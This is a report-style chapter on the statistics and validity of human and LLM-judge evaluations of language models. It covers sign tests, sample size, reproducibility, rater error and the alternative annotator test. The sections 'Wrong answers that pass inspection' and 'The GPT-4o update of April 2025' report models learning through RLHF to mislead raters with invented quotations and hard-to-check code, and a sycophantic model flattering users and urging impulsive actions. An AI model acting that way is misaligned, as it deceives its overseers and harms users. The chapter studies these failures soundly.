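The three experts had defined the framework, supervised the data collection and written 50 test prompts each. They could judge well whether the training had taught their framework, but we cannot infer from their approval that other scholars or ordinary users would like the answers. Hiding the models' names may also have reduced bias less than usual, since the experts could have recognised the kind of answer they had spent a year writing.

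The choice of prompts had a large effect. The SFT-data model beat the baseline by 80.0% to 6.7% on Expert 1's prompts, but only by 33.3% to 20.7% on Expert 2's, where the difference was not significant. Its overall win rate of 51.3% is an average over three quite different sets of prompts. Expert 1 favoured the new models more on self-written prompts than on the others. The prompts themselves, rather than bias, probably explain most of this difference, because all three experts gave the SFT-data model its highest win rate on Expert 1's prompts.

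Length is harder to separate from quality. The SFT-data model's answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152, and a larger difference in length correlated with a higher chance of winning (0.36). Some of the extra length was intended, because the framework calls for context and mention of scholarly disagreement. The third model's answers averaged 335 words, so length is unlikely to explain any difference between the two new models.

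#### Flat benchmarks

The researchers also ran the models on twelve public benchmarks in Arabic and English, and both new models scored within 1.8 points of the baseline on every one. On PalmX Islamic, a test of knowledge about Islam, the baseline scored 74.21 and both new models scored 74.01. These results are compatible with the experts' judgments because a multiple-choice test of facts does not measure whether an answer reasons within a framework or treats scholarly disagreement fairly. The benchmark scores are evidence that the new data did little damage to other abilities.

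### A sign test for wins and losses

The sign test is a simple way to check whether a lead in pairwise comparisons could be chance. It ignores ties and compares the wins, $W$, and losses, $L$, with tosses of a fair coin. For samples of more than about 20,

$$z=\frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}}$$

If the two models are equally good, $z$ falls above 1.96 or below $-1.96$ only about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

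The table below applies the test to the comparisons in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, where each percentage of the 200 questions converts to a whole number of wins or losses. The z values and intervals were calculated for this report from the paper's published percentages. The intervals use Wilson's method, which remains accurate for small samples.

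| Fine-grained RLHF compared with | Wins | Losses | z | Win rate without ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference RLHF, overall quality | 61 | 49 | 1.1 | 55% (46–64%) |
| Preference RLHF, completeness | 39 | 19 | 2.6 | 67% (54–78%) |
| SFT, completeness | 46 | 23 | 2.8 | 67% (55–77%) |
| SFT-Full, completeness | 44 | 34 | 1.1 | 56% (45–67%) |

If the two models were equally good, one would still lead overall by 61 to 49 or more about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore does not establish that raters preferred fine-grained RLHF overall. Nor does it establish that the models were equally good, since the interval includes both a small deficit and a lead of almost two to one. The completeness results against preference RLHF and SFT are much harder to attribute to chance.

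Testing several comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. With four independent tests of equally good models, that chance is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single test. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, includes Holm's correction for this problem. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. For the four comparisons above, the two smallest p-values, about .006 and .009, become about .02 and .03, so both completeness results remain significant.

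### How many comparisons are enough

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If the new model's true win rate without ties is $p$, the number of non-tied comparisons needed for 80% power is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. For a true split of 55 to 45, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40, and dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 780. For a 90% power target, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

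| True split | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 47 | 61 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 | 259 |
| 55 to 45 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52 to 48 | 4,900 | 6,560 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) approximates the number needed for 90% power as $2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. For a 55% win rate, this formula gives 1,052 comparisons, which matches the table.

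Ties increase the number of questions a study needs. Wu and colleagues' raters called 45% of the overall comparisons ties, so getting 780 non-tied comparisons would have required about 1,420 questions, and the study used 200. With only 110 non-tied comparisons, it had about an 18% chance of detecting a true 55 to 45 split.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the difference before choosing a sample size. In one worked example, a new model wins 56% of 50 judgements, and the shortcut gives a target of 731. But the pilot's 95% interval runs from about 42% to 69%, so the true requirement could be below 100 or many thousands. It's safer to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

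Studies that are too small also distort the differences they do find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes a population in which 65% of people prefer system B. A study of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a result in B's favour is significant only if at least 18 (72%) choose B, so every such result exaggerates B's lead. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated ones.

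#### What researchers usually do

Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons with baselines from papers at a major language-processing conference in 2019, all using rating scales. Raters judged 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. Card and colleagues then simulated such studies, using larger data sets to estimate how much raters and items vary. Given the variation in most of those data sets, a study with three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the scale or more, which is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

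Evaluation practice has changed little since then. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. The median study had three raters and 170 samples. If each sample gives one non-tied comparison, 170 samples are enough to detect a split of about 61 to 39. None of the papers used a power calculation to choose its sample size. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as significance or confidence, and 46% reported agreement between raters.

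*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that good models differ less often and more subtly, so telling them apart takes more judgements. Open voting has the same difficulty, although it collects far more votes than most studies. Lee found that 17.6% of Arena model pairs with at least 200 non-tied votes had win rates between 40% and 60%. For a data set of code comparisons, the figure was 41%.

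### Judgements that are not independent

These calculations assume that every judgement is a fresh piece of evidence. If three raters judge the same pair of answers and always agree, 450 judgements contain no more information than 150. When the judgements are partly related, a standard approximation for the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the total number of judgements, $m$ the number per prompt, and $\rho$ the correlation between two judgements of the same prompt. In the simple case without ties, $\rho$ is the same quantity as kappa. High agreement therefore means that additional raters add little new information, and low agreement means that they add a lot. With three raters and a correlation of 0.142, 450 judgements are worth about 350.

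The choice of test matters in the comparison between Sencar and colleagues' two new models. The experts preferred the model with added preference data 126 times and the other model 94 times. A sign test that treats these judgements as independent gives $z=2.2$ and a two-sided p-value of about .03, which would count as significant. The researchers' own test on majority votes gave a one-sided p-value of .166, or about .33 two-sided.

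Correlation between judgements of the same prompt probably explains only a small part of that gap, because a kappa of 0.036 implies that the judgements were almost independent. Majority voting also discards information, since it counts a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one and dropped the 25.3% of prompts on which the experts gave three different judgements. Another option is to keep every judgement but resample whole prompts when estimating uncertainty, as *evalci* does for repeated answers to the same question.

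Even so, the result would remain doubtful because there were only three experts, and one of them saw no difference. Adding prompts would make the estimate of these three experts' preferences more precise, but it would not show what a fourth expert would prefer. The strength of a conclusion about experts in general depends on the number of experts as well as the number of judgements.

The same problem arises with training runs. All the answers from one run share whatever luck that run had. If the true win rate varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, then the standard error (SE) of the measured win rate is given by

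$$\text{SE}^2\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}$$

for $n$ comparisons spread over $R$ runs. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is five percentage points. With 110 comparisons and three runs, the standard error is 5.6 points instead of the 4.8 that a sign test assumes. With 10,000 comparisons it would still be 2.9 points, because further answers from the same three runs cannot reduce the second term. Wu and colleagues drew their answers from three training runs, which is better than one but too few to estimate this variation well. Sencar and colleagues trained each of their models once, so their tests apply to those particular models more than to the data used to train them.

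A mixed-effects model can account for several language models, shared prompts and groups of related prompts in one analysis. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats the language model as the effect of interest and the prompts, or groups of prompts, as sources of random variation. Comparing models on the same prompts can make a test more sensitive, because a hard prompt lowers every model's score without affecting the difference between models. Card and colleagues recommend similar methods for human ratings, with terms for each rater's general strictness and for how strongly that rater responds to the difference between models.

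### Repeating a human evaluation

A significance test estimates what would happen with another sample of the same kind, but repeating the evaluation with new raters checks this most directly. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight such repeats of six published experiments. The laboratories followed the original designs closely and had detailed information from the original researchers. The table shows three of the experiments, with one score per system in the same order each time.

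| What raters judged | Raters in each study | Original scores | Repeat scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries (share chosen best minus share chosen worst) | 7 | 0.06, −0.13, −0.18, 0.26 | 0.08, −0.13, −0.19, 0.25 |
| Readability of questions and answers (1 to 5) | 5 | 4.71, 4.08, 4.95 | 3.85, 3.14, 4.38 |
| Scientific definitions with a factual error (both raters agree) | 2 | 16%, 33%, 67% | 57%, 51%, 54% |

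The summary scores barely changed. In the readability study, the new raters were stricter but ranked the three systems in the same order, so a comparison with a baseline would have replicated, though the scores would not have. In the factual-error study, both the scores and the order changed. The original raters found errors in four times as many of the third system's definitions as of the first's, whereas the new raters found errors in slightly fewer of the third's than of the first's.

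Two other experiments gave conflicting results. When raters scored how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, the system with the highest original score, 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat with 46. Two laboratories, each using four raters, repeated a comparison of two summarisers. One found the same winner as the original experiment, and the other found the opposite. In the sixth experiment, which used about 120 raters in each repeat, both laboratories reproduced the original order of all four systems.

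Belz and colleagues combined these results with those of earlier rounds, for a total of 26 experiments. They measured how far scores varied between studies, relative to the average score. Scores varied less when evaluations had more raters and only two or three possible answers. Relative judgements, such as choosing the better of two outputs, varied less on average than separate ratings of each output. The two worst results came from asking raters to count redundancies and facts that contradicted the source.

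These patterns come from existing studies that differed in many ways at once, so they do not prove that any one feature makes an evaluation repeatable. The measure also magnifies small differences when errors are rare. If one group of raters finds an average of 0.2 contradictions per text and another finds 0.6, the second figure is three times the first, even though both groups found few. In the same experiment, raters' counts of facts that the source supported were fairly similar in each repeat.

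The results still suggest that error rates may be harder to reproduce than preferences. Wu and colleagues gave their workers feedback and passages, which probably helped the workers agree. The two people who judged the scientific definitions could search the internet instead, so they may have relied on different sources.

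## When raters are misled

Raters who agree can all be wrong. If two people don't know when Amundsen reached the South Pole, both may approve an answer with the wrong date. Their agreement is a sign of reliability, which means that repeated judgements give the same result, but it doesn't establish validity, which means that the judgements measure what the researchers want to know, such as whether an answer is true.

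Judgements need some reliability to be valid, since a rater who gives opposite verdicts on the same question must be wrong in one of them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should establish that ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing preference data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't show which verdict was right.

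### How training exploits the difference

Suppose a share $e$ of a model's answers contains a false statement. Raters catch a share $s$ of those answers, and wrongly mark a share $f$ of the sound ones. The error rate they report is

$$r = s\,e + f\,(1-e)$$

Suppose that an old and a new model both make a false statement in 20% of answers, and that raters never mark a correct answer as false. If raters catch 60% of the old model's errors but only 30% of the new model's, the reported error rate falls from 12% to 6%, although the true rate is still 20%. Collecting more judgements would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

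Preference training can cause such a change without anyone intending it. The reward model learns what raters approve, so the language model isn't penalised for errors they miss. Stating a falsehood more smoothly can earn as much reward as correcting it, and may be easier to learn. When Stiennon and colleagues over-optimised their reward model, raters noticed that the summaries had become worse. When raters are misled, their approval rises instead, so a human evaluation won't reveal the problem.

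In existing preference data, raters have sometimes preferred bad answers. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used data set, with the choices of eight reward models. For about 26% of the labels, at most three of the eight models agreed with the label. In one pair, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

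Reward models also learn from human preferences, so their disagreement with a label doesn't prove by itself that the label is wrong. The researchers had three people relabel 160 pairs. Where most of the new raters and all eight reward models opposed the original label, they attributed 64% of cases to plain mistakes. Random mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, but mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer are worse because the model can learn to produce that kind.

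### Confident answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which errors an overall score reflects. One group of crowd workers scored 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors in the same texts. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

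Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, so the data were unlikely to reveal one.

The low weight for factual errors may mean that raters cared little about them or didn't notice them. The weight may also be low partly because the error labels are noisy, which pushes a regression weight towards zero. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals.

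A second experiment suggested that raters missed some errors. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and they themselves checked a sample of the answers. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
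| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers thought the authoritative answers had the fewest factual errors, while the researchers found the most in them. The researchers' percentages correspond to only about 50 or 60 answers per row, such as 6 of 48 and 14 of 57, so the true rates for the two tones may not differ. But equal rates would not explain why crowd workers reported three times as many errors in the cautious answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

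Assertive answers also tended to receive higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of perceived quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but they call it preliminary because the models differ in many other ways.

### Imitated style

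Supervised fine-tuning can mislead raters too. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. They had 71 crowd workers compare these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model was which. Three workers judged each pair, and by majority vote they rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

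The results were different on tests with known answers. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17% | 20% |
| Imitation of ChatGPT on varied prompts | 10% | 15% |
| Imitation of ChatGPT on similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and a second ChatGPT answer 83%. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained a machine-learning algorithm with an introduction, a list and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation was completely wrong.

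The drop on Natural Questions may overstate the loss of knowledge, because scoring requires an exact match and a correct answer inside a longer sentence can count as wrong. Raters were also right that imitation had improved the models, which followed instructions far better than before. Their ratings were misleading only as evidence that the models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. The researchers contributed to this by leaving out programming questions, which crowd workers could not reliably check.

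### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured correctness and human approval separately, before and after RLHF. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code that had to pass about 34 tests. For both tasks, RLHF started from an SFT model.

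The researchers tried two reward models on the reading task, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument and could consult the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

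| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that both models got wrong. In the first reading experiment, people misjudged the RLHF model's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

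The RLHF model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the SFT model's attempt, whose clearer layout exposed its mistake. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, the RLHF model invented more convincing quotations and contradicted itself less.

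#### A partial replication

The result may reflect this training setup more than RLHF in general. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found from the code that training used only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. Training could therefore teach the model to give convincing answers but could do little to make them correct.

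The critics repeated the experiment with the Arena-based reward, full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again left out the information missing from the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other reading experiment, and they examined the programming task only briefly. Training on that task had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

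Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check everything either. The paper doesn't mention this choice. The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model trains on a reward that cannot detect those errors. They don't show how large the effect is when the reward model has the information it needs.

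### Length as a cue

A longer answer can look more thorough than it is. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends controlling for answer length in evaluations to reduce this bias.

| New model's answer | Comparisons | New model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 140 | 98 (70%) |
| About the same length | 40 | 20 (50%) |
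| Shorter | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All | 200 | 124 (62%) |

Matching keeps only the pairs of similar length, where the new model wins 50% of the time. It is easy to understand but discards 160 of the 200 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the win rate on the remaining 40 runs from about 35% to 65%. The remaining prompts may also be unusual, for example because they call for short answers.

A regression like Arena's style adjustment uses all the comparisons. Suppose the difference in length is set to 1, 0 and −1 for the three groups. In the best fit, being longer multiplies the new model's odds of winning by about 2.3, and its win rate at equal length is again 50%. The estimate depends on the assumed relationship between length and winning, especially if few pairs have similar lengths.

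Researchers can also set a length limit for both models before generating answers. This avoids statistical correction, but the answers may differ from those users would get. The two models' answers may also still differ in length, since one model may write up to the limit while the other stops early, as happened with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

All these methods can remove a real improvement. If the prompts ask for instructions and the new model's answers are longer because they include steps the baseline leaves out, the table could look the same as if raters had rewarded padding. An adjusted win rate of 50% would then mean only that the new model is no better when it, too, leaves out steps. Sencar and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, since their framework calls for longer answers.

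Researchers can tell the two cases apart by counting the missing facts and useless sentences in the longer answers. They can also have raters compare an answer with a padded copy of itself, which measures the preference for length directly. If the extra text is useful, the raw win rate is the better estimate of what users gain.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure of this kind occurred in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

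The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the changes, so it remains uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

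Before the release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, including most of those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No evaluation before the release measured sycophancy, and the testers did not explicitly identify it in their hands-on testing, partly because some of them were more concerned about tone and style.

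OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' vague objections and released the model. The problem was clear two days later, on Sunday. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April.

The users' ratings may have accurately reflected what people liked at that moment, but they were a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. Pairwise comparisons of single answers have the same limitation, because raters never see what happens after someone follows the advice.

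### Experts and lay readers

Lay raters and experts can disagree about whether a model is better and by how much. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and trained writers to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. In one condition, the researchers prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with instructions and examples. In the other, they fine-tuned a separate version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

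The readers were 28 people with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated members of the public. They chose between a human-written excerpt and an AI-written one without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred the AI excerpt. The figures for prompted models are approximate conversions of the paper's odds ratios.

| AI excerpt and question | Trained writers | General readers |
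|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |

Trained writers and general readers gave opposite verdicts on the prompted models' writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, but general readers did so by a significantly wider margin. On writing quality, the AI's win rate rose by 31 points among trained writers and 13 among general readers, so an evaluation with general readers alone would have shown a much smaller benefit from fine-tuning. The prompted and fine-tuned conditions used different sets of models and authors, so these gains are only a rough comparison.

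Trained writers also agreed with one another much more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.67 compared with 0.12 on the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts. Literary quality has no objective standard, so this agreement doesn't show that the writers were right. The same group had written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own, and they may have shared an idea of good prose that other readers don't. A publisher of popular fiction might reasonably care more about the general readers' judgments.

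Lay preferences are less reassuring in emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. When instructed to act as a friend, the model endorsed the writer's account of events and moral judgement of others more often, and offered other interpretations less often, than when instructed to act as a therapist. Lay raters found the two versions similarly helpful.

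Even when asked directly about endorsement, a majority of lay raters recognised only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had found. The study changed the model's instructions rather than its training, but a reward based on these lay ratings would have done little to favour the therapist's behaviour over the friend's.

Crowd workers can also miss the opposite fault, dismissiveness. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of the conversations where experts considered the replies dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. A majority of the crowd would have been wrong less often, however, since the 48% includes conversations where only one worker made this mistake.

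### Remedies and the evidence for them

Giving raters a source helps them catch factual errors only if they have time to use it. Hosking and colleagues told workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the pay rates imply that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, including all the other error questions. Wu and colleagues' workers had more time and were given short, relevant passages. They usually agreed with each other about factual errors, although nobody measured their accuracy against independent experts.

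More time should help raters judge long texts. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from people who had no time limit, so careful readers can evidently answer the questions. But the study did not give a second group more time to judge the same arguments, so it doesn't show how much time would have been enough.

Experts notice faults that lay raters overlook, but only if their expertise matches the fault. In Wen and colleagues' study, the models misled even experienced readers and programmers. Developers also need to decide in advance what to do when experts object to a model that users like. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy.

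Separate error questions direct raters' attention to faults that an overall score may hide. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores from people who had first checked for errors correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than scores from people who had not. But a rater's answer to one question can still affect the others. When the researchers showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt, the raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, which the switch could not have caused. A bad first impression had apparently affected their other judgements. Asking different people about different errors would at least keep one person's low opinion from affecting every category.

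Those switched answers also served as hidden checks. Raters scored them lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly everyone was paying attention. Similar checks did not prevent crowd workers from missing most factual errors, so researchers have to plant false statements to measure how well raters find them.

Planted errors make it possible to correct a reported error rate. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

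$$e=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Chi and colleagues' lay raters caught 60% of endorsements and wrongly marked 14% of replies that contained none. At that accuracy, true endorsement rates of 20% and 40% would appear as 23% and 32%, so raters would see less than half of the real difference. The correction recovers the real difference if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Researchers should plant errors in both models' answers, because the new model's style may make the same error harder to find.

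The least tested remedy is to show raters a critique written by another model. Wen and colleagues list critiques, generated tests and debates between models as possible aids, but note that most studies of these aids did not use subtle, misleading errors. Results for debate are mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

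A critique can also be wrong. Hosking and colleagues cite research by Si and colleagues in which people relied too much on a model's convincing but incorrect explanations. A fair trial would therefore measure raters' accuracy with and without critiques on answers whose correctness is known, and report the results for mistaken critiques separately.

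## Language models as substitutes for human raters

An LLM judge can compare two models' answers to thousands of prompts in an afternoon, at a small fraction of the cost of human raters. It can apply the same instructions to every model a team trains in a year, while groups of human raters change and differ in strictness. The large number of comparisons matters most when two models are similar in quality, because detecting a small difference takes more comparisons than most human studies collect. However, collecting more judgements does not correct a judge's consistent bias towards one model's style.

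### Three standards for a judge

Researchers can test whether a language model judge prefers the same answers as human raters on individual prompts, ranks models in the same order, or finds the same errors. A judge can do one of these without doing the others.

Suppose raters prefer the new model's answer on a share $p$ of prompts, with no ties. The judge agrees with them on a share $a_N$ of those prompts, and on a share $a_B$ of the prompts where they prefer the baseline. The new model's win rate according to the judge is then

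$$\hat p = a_N\,p+(1-a_B)(1-p)$$

In each row of this invented example, the judge agrees with raters on 70% of all prompts.

| Win rate according to raters | $a_N$ | $a_B$ | Win rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 54% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 85% | 60% | 58% |

When a language model judge's mistakes fall evenly on both models, its ratings identify the right winner but understate the lead. When the mistakes favour the new model, the ratings can show a lead that doesn't exist or the wrong winner. This problem is especially likely in comparisons between SFT and preference-trained models, because preference training often changes length and tone, which can influence a judge.

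### The alternative annotator test

A judge's 70% agreement with raters is hard to interpret without knowing how well the raters agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether a judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its members does. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test has five steps:

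1. Set one rater aside. For each item, calculate how well the judge's label matches the remaining raters' labels, and how well the absent rater's label matches them.
2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the judge matches at least as well as the absent rater, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the absent rater matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost. The recommended values are 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
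4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Pass the judge if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

The third step uses a paired t-test. With $n$ items, and $s$ as the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, the statistic is

$$t=\frac{\rho^h-\rho^f-\varepsilon}{s/\sqrt n}$$

Suppose three experts label 100 items, and one of them is set aside to be compared with the judge. The judge matches the other two experts better on 20 items, the expert who was set aside matches them better on 25, and the two tie on 55. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.75, $\rho^h$ is 0.80 and $s$ is about 0.67. With an allowance of 0.2, $t$ is about −2.2 and the one-sided p-value is about .014, so the judge succeeds, but with an allowance of 0.1, $t$ is −0.7 and the judge fails.

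If the figures are the same for the other two experts, the judge passes at the recommended allowance for experts, even though each expert predicted their colleagues' labels slightly better than the judge did. Passing therefore means the judge is not much worse than a typical rater, after allowing for its lower cost.

#### Results

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten data sets. The table shows how many models passed on five of those data sets when the prompt contained no worked examples.

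| Task | Raters | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering yes-or-no questions about climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews | Crowd | 5 of 6 |
| Assessing emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Rating summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Comparing conversations with two models (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0 of 6 |

Two judges passed the test on SummEval when the prompt included four worked examples. No judge passed with any prompting method on MT-Bench, which is the closest of the ten tasks to a comparison between trained models. GPT-4o did not succeed against any of the three MT-Bench experts, although it chose their majority preference on 68% of items and pairs of experts agreed on 66%. Each expert had labelled only about 82 items, so a judge almost as good as the experts could still have failed.

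The outcome depends heavily on the allowance, $\varepsilon$. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of the models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every data set with $\varepsilon$ above 0.3, and nearly all failed with it below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose $\varepsilon$ before they see the results.

A judge can also pass by giving the most common label. Experts gave 89% of the SummEval summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral, one of the weaker models, also gave mostly top scores. It passed on that criterion even though its ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.12 across the whole data set. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting rare labels more heavily in such cases.

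#### A version for changing groups of raters

The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items, but preference data often come from a large pool of people who each judge a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and at least three human labels for each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures how much the chance-corrected agreement changes. By default, a judge passes if there is good evidence that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must stay above 0.56 with the judge included.

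Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. In many of those cases the judge raised agreement, which suggests that it captured the raters' shared opinion better than a typical rater did. A judge that would pass with 300 items often needed only about 100.

The test is not very informative when the raters share no clear opinion, so Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2. In Sencar and colleagues' experiment with three Islamic scholars, agreement was 0.142. By that guideline, the test could not have shown whether a language model judge could replace one of the scholars.

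### Whose judgements the judge matches

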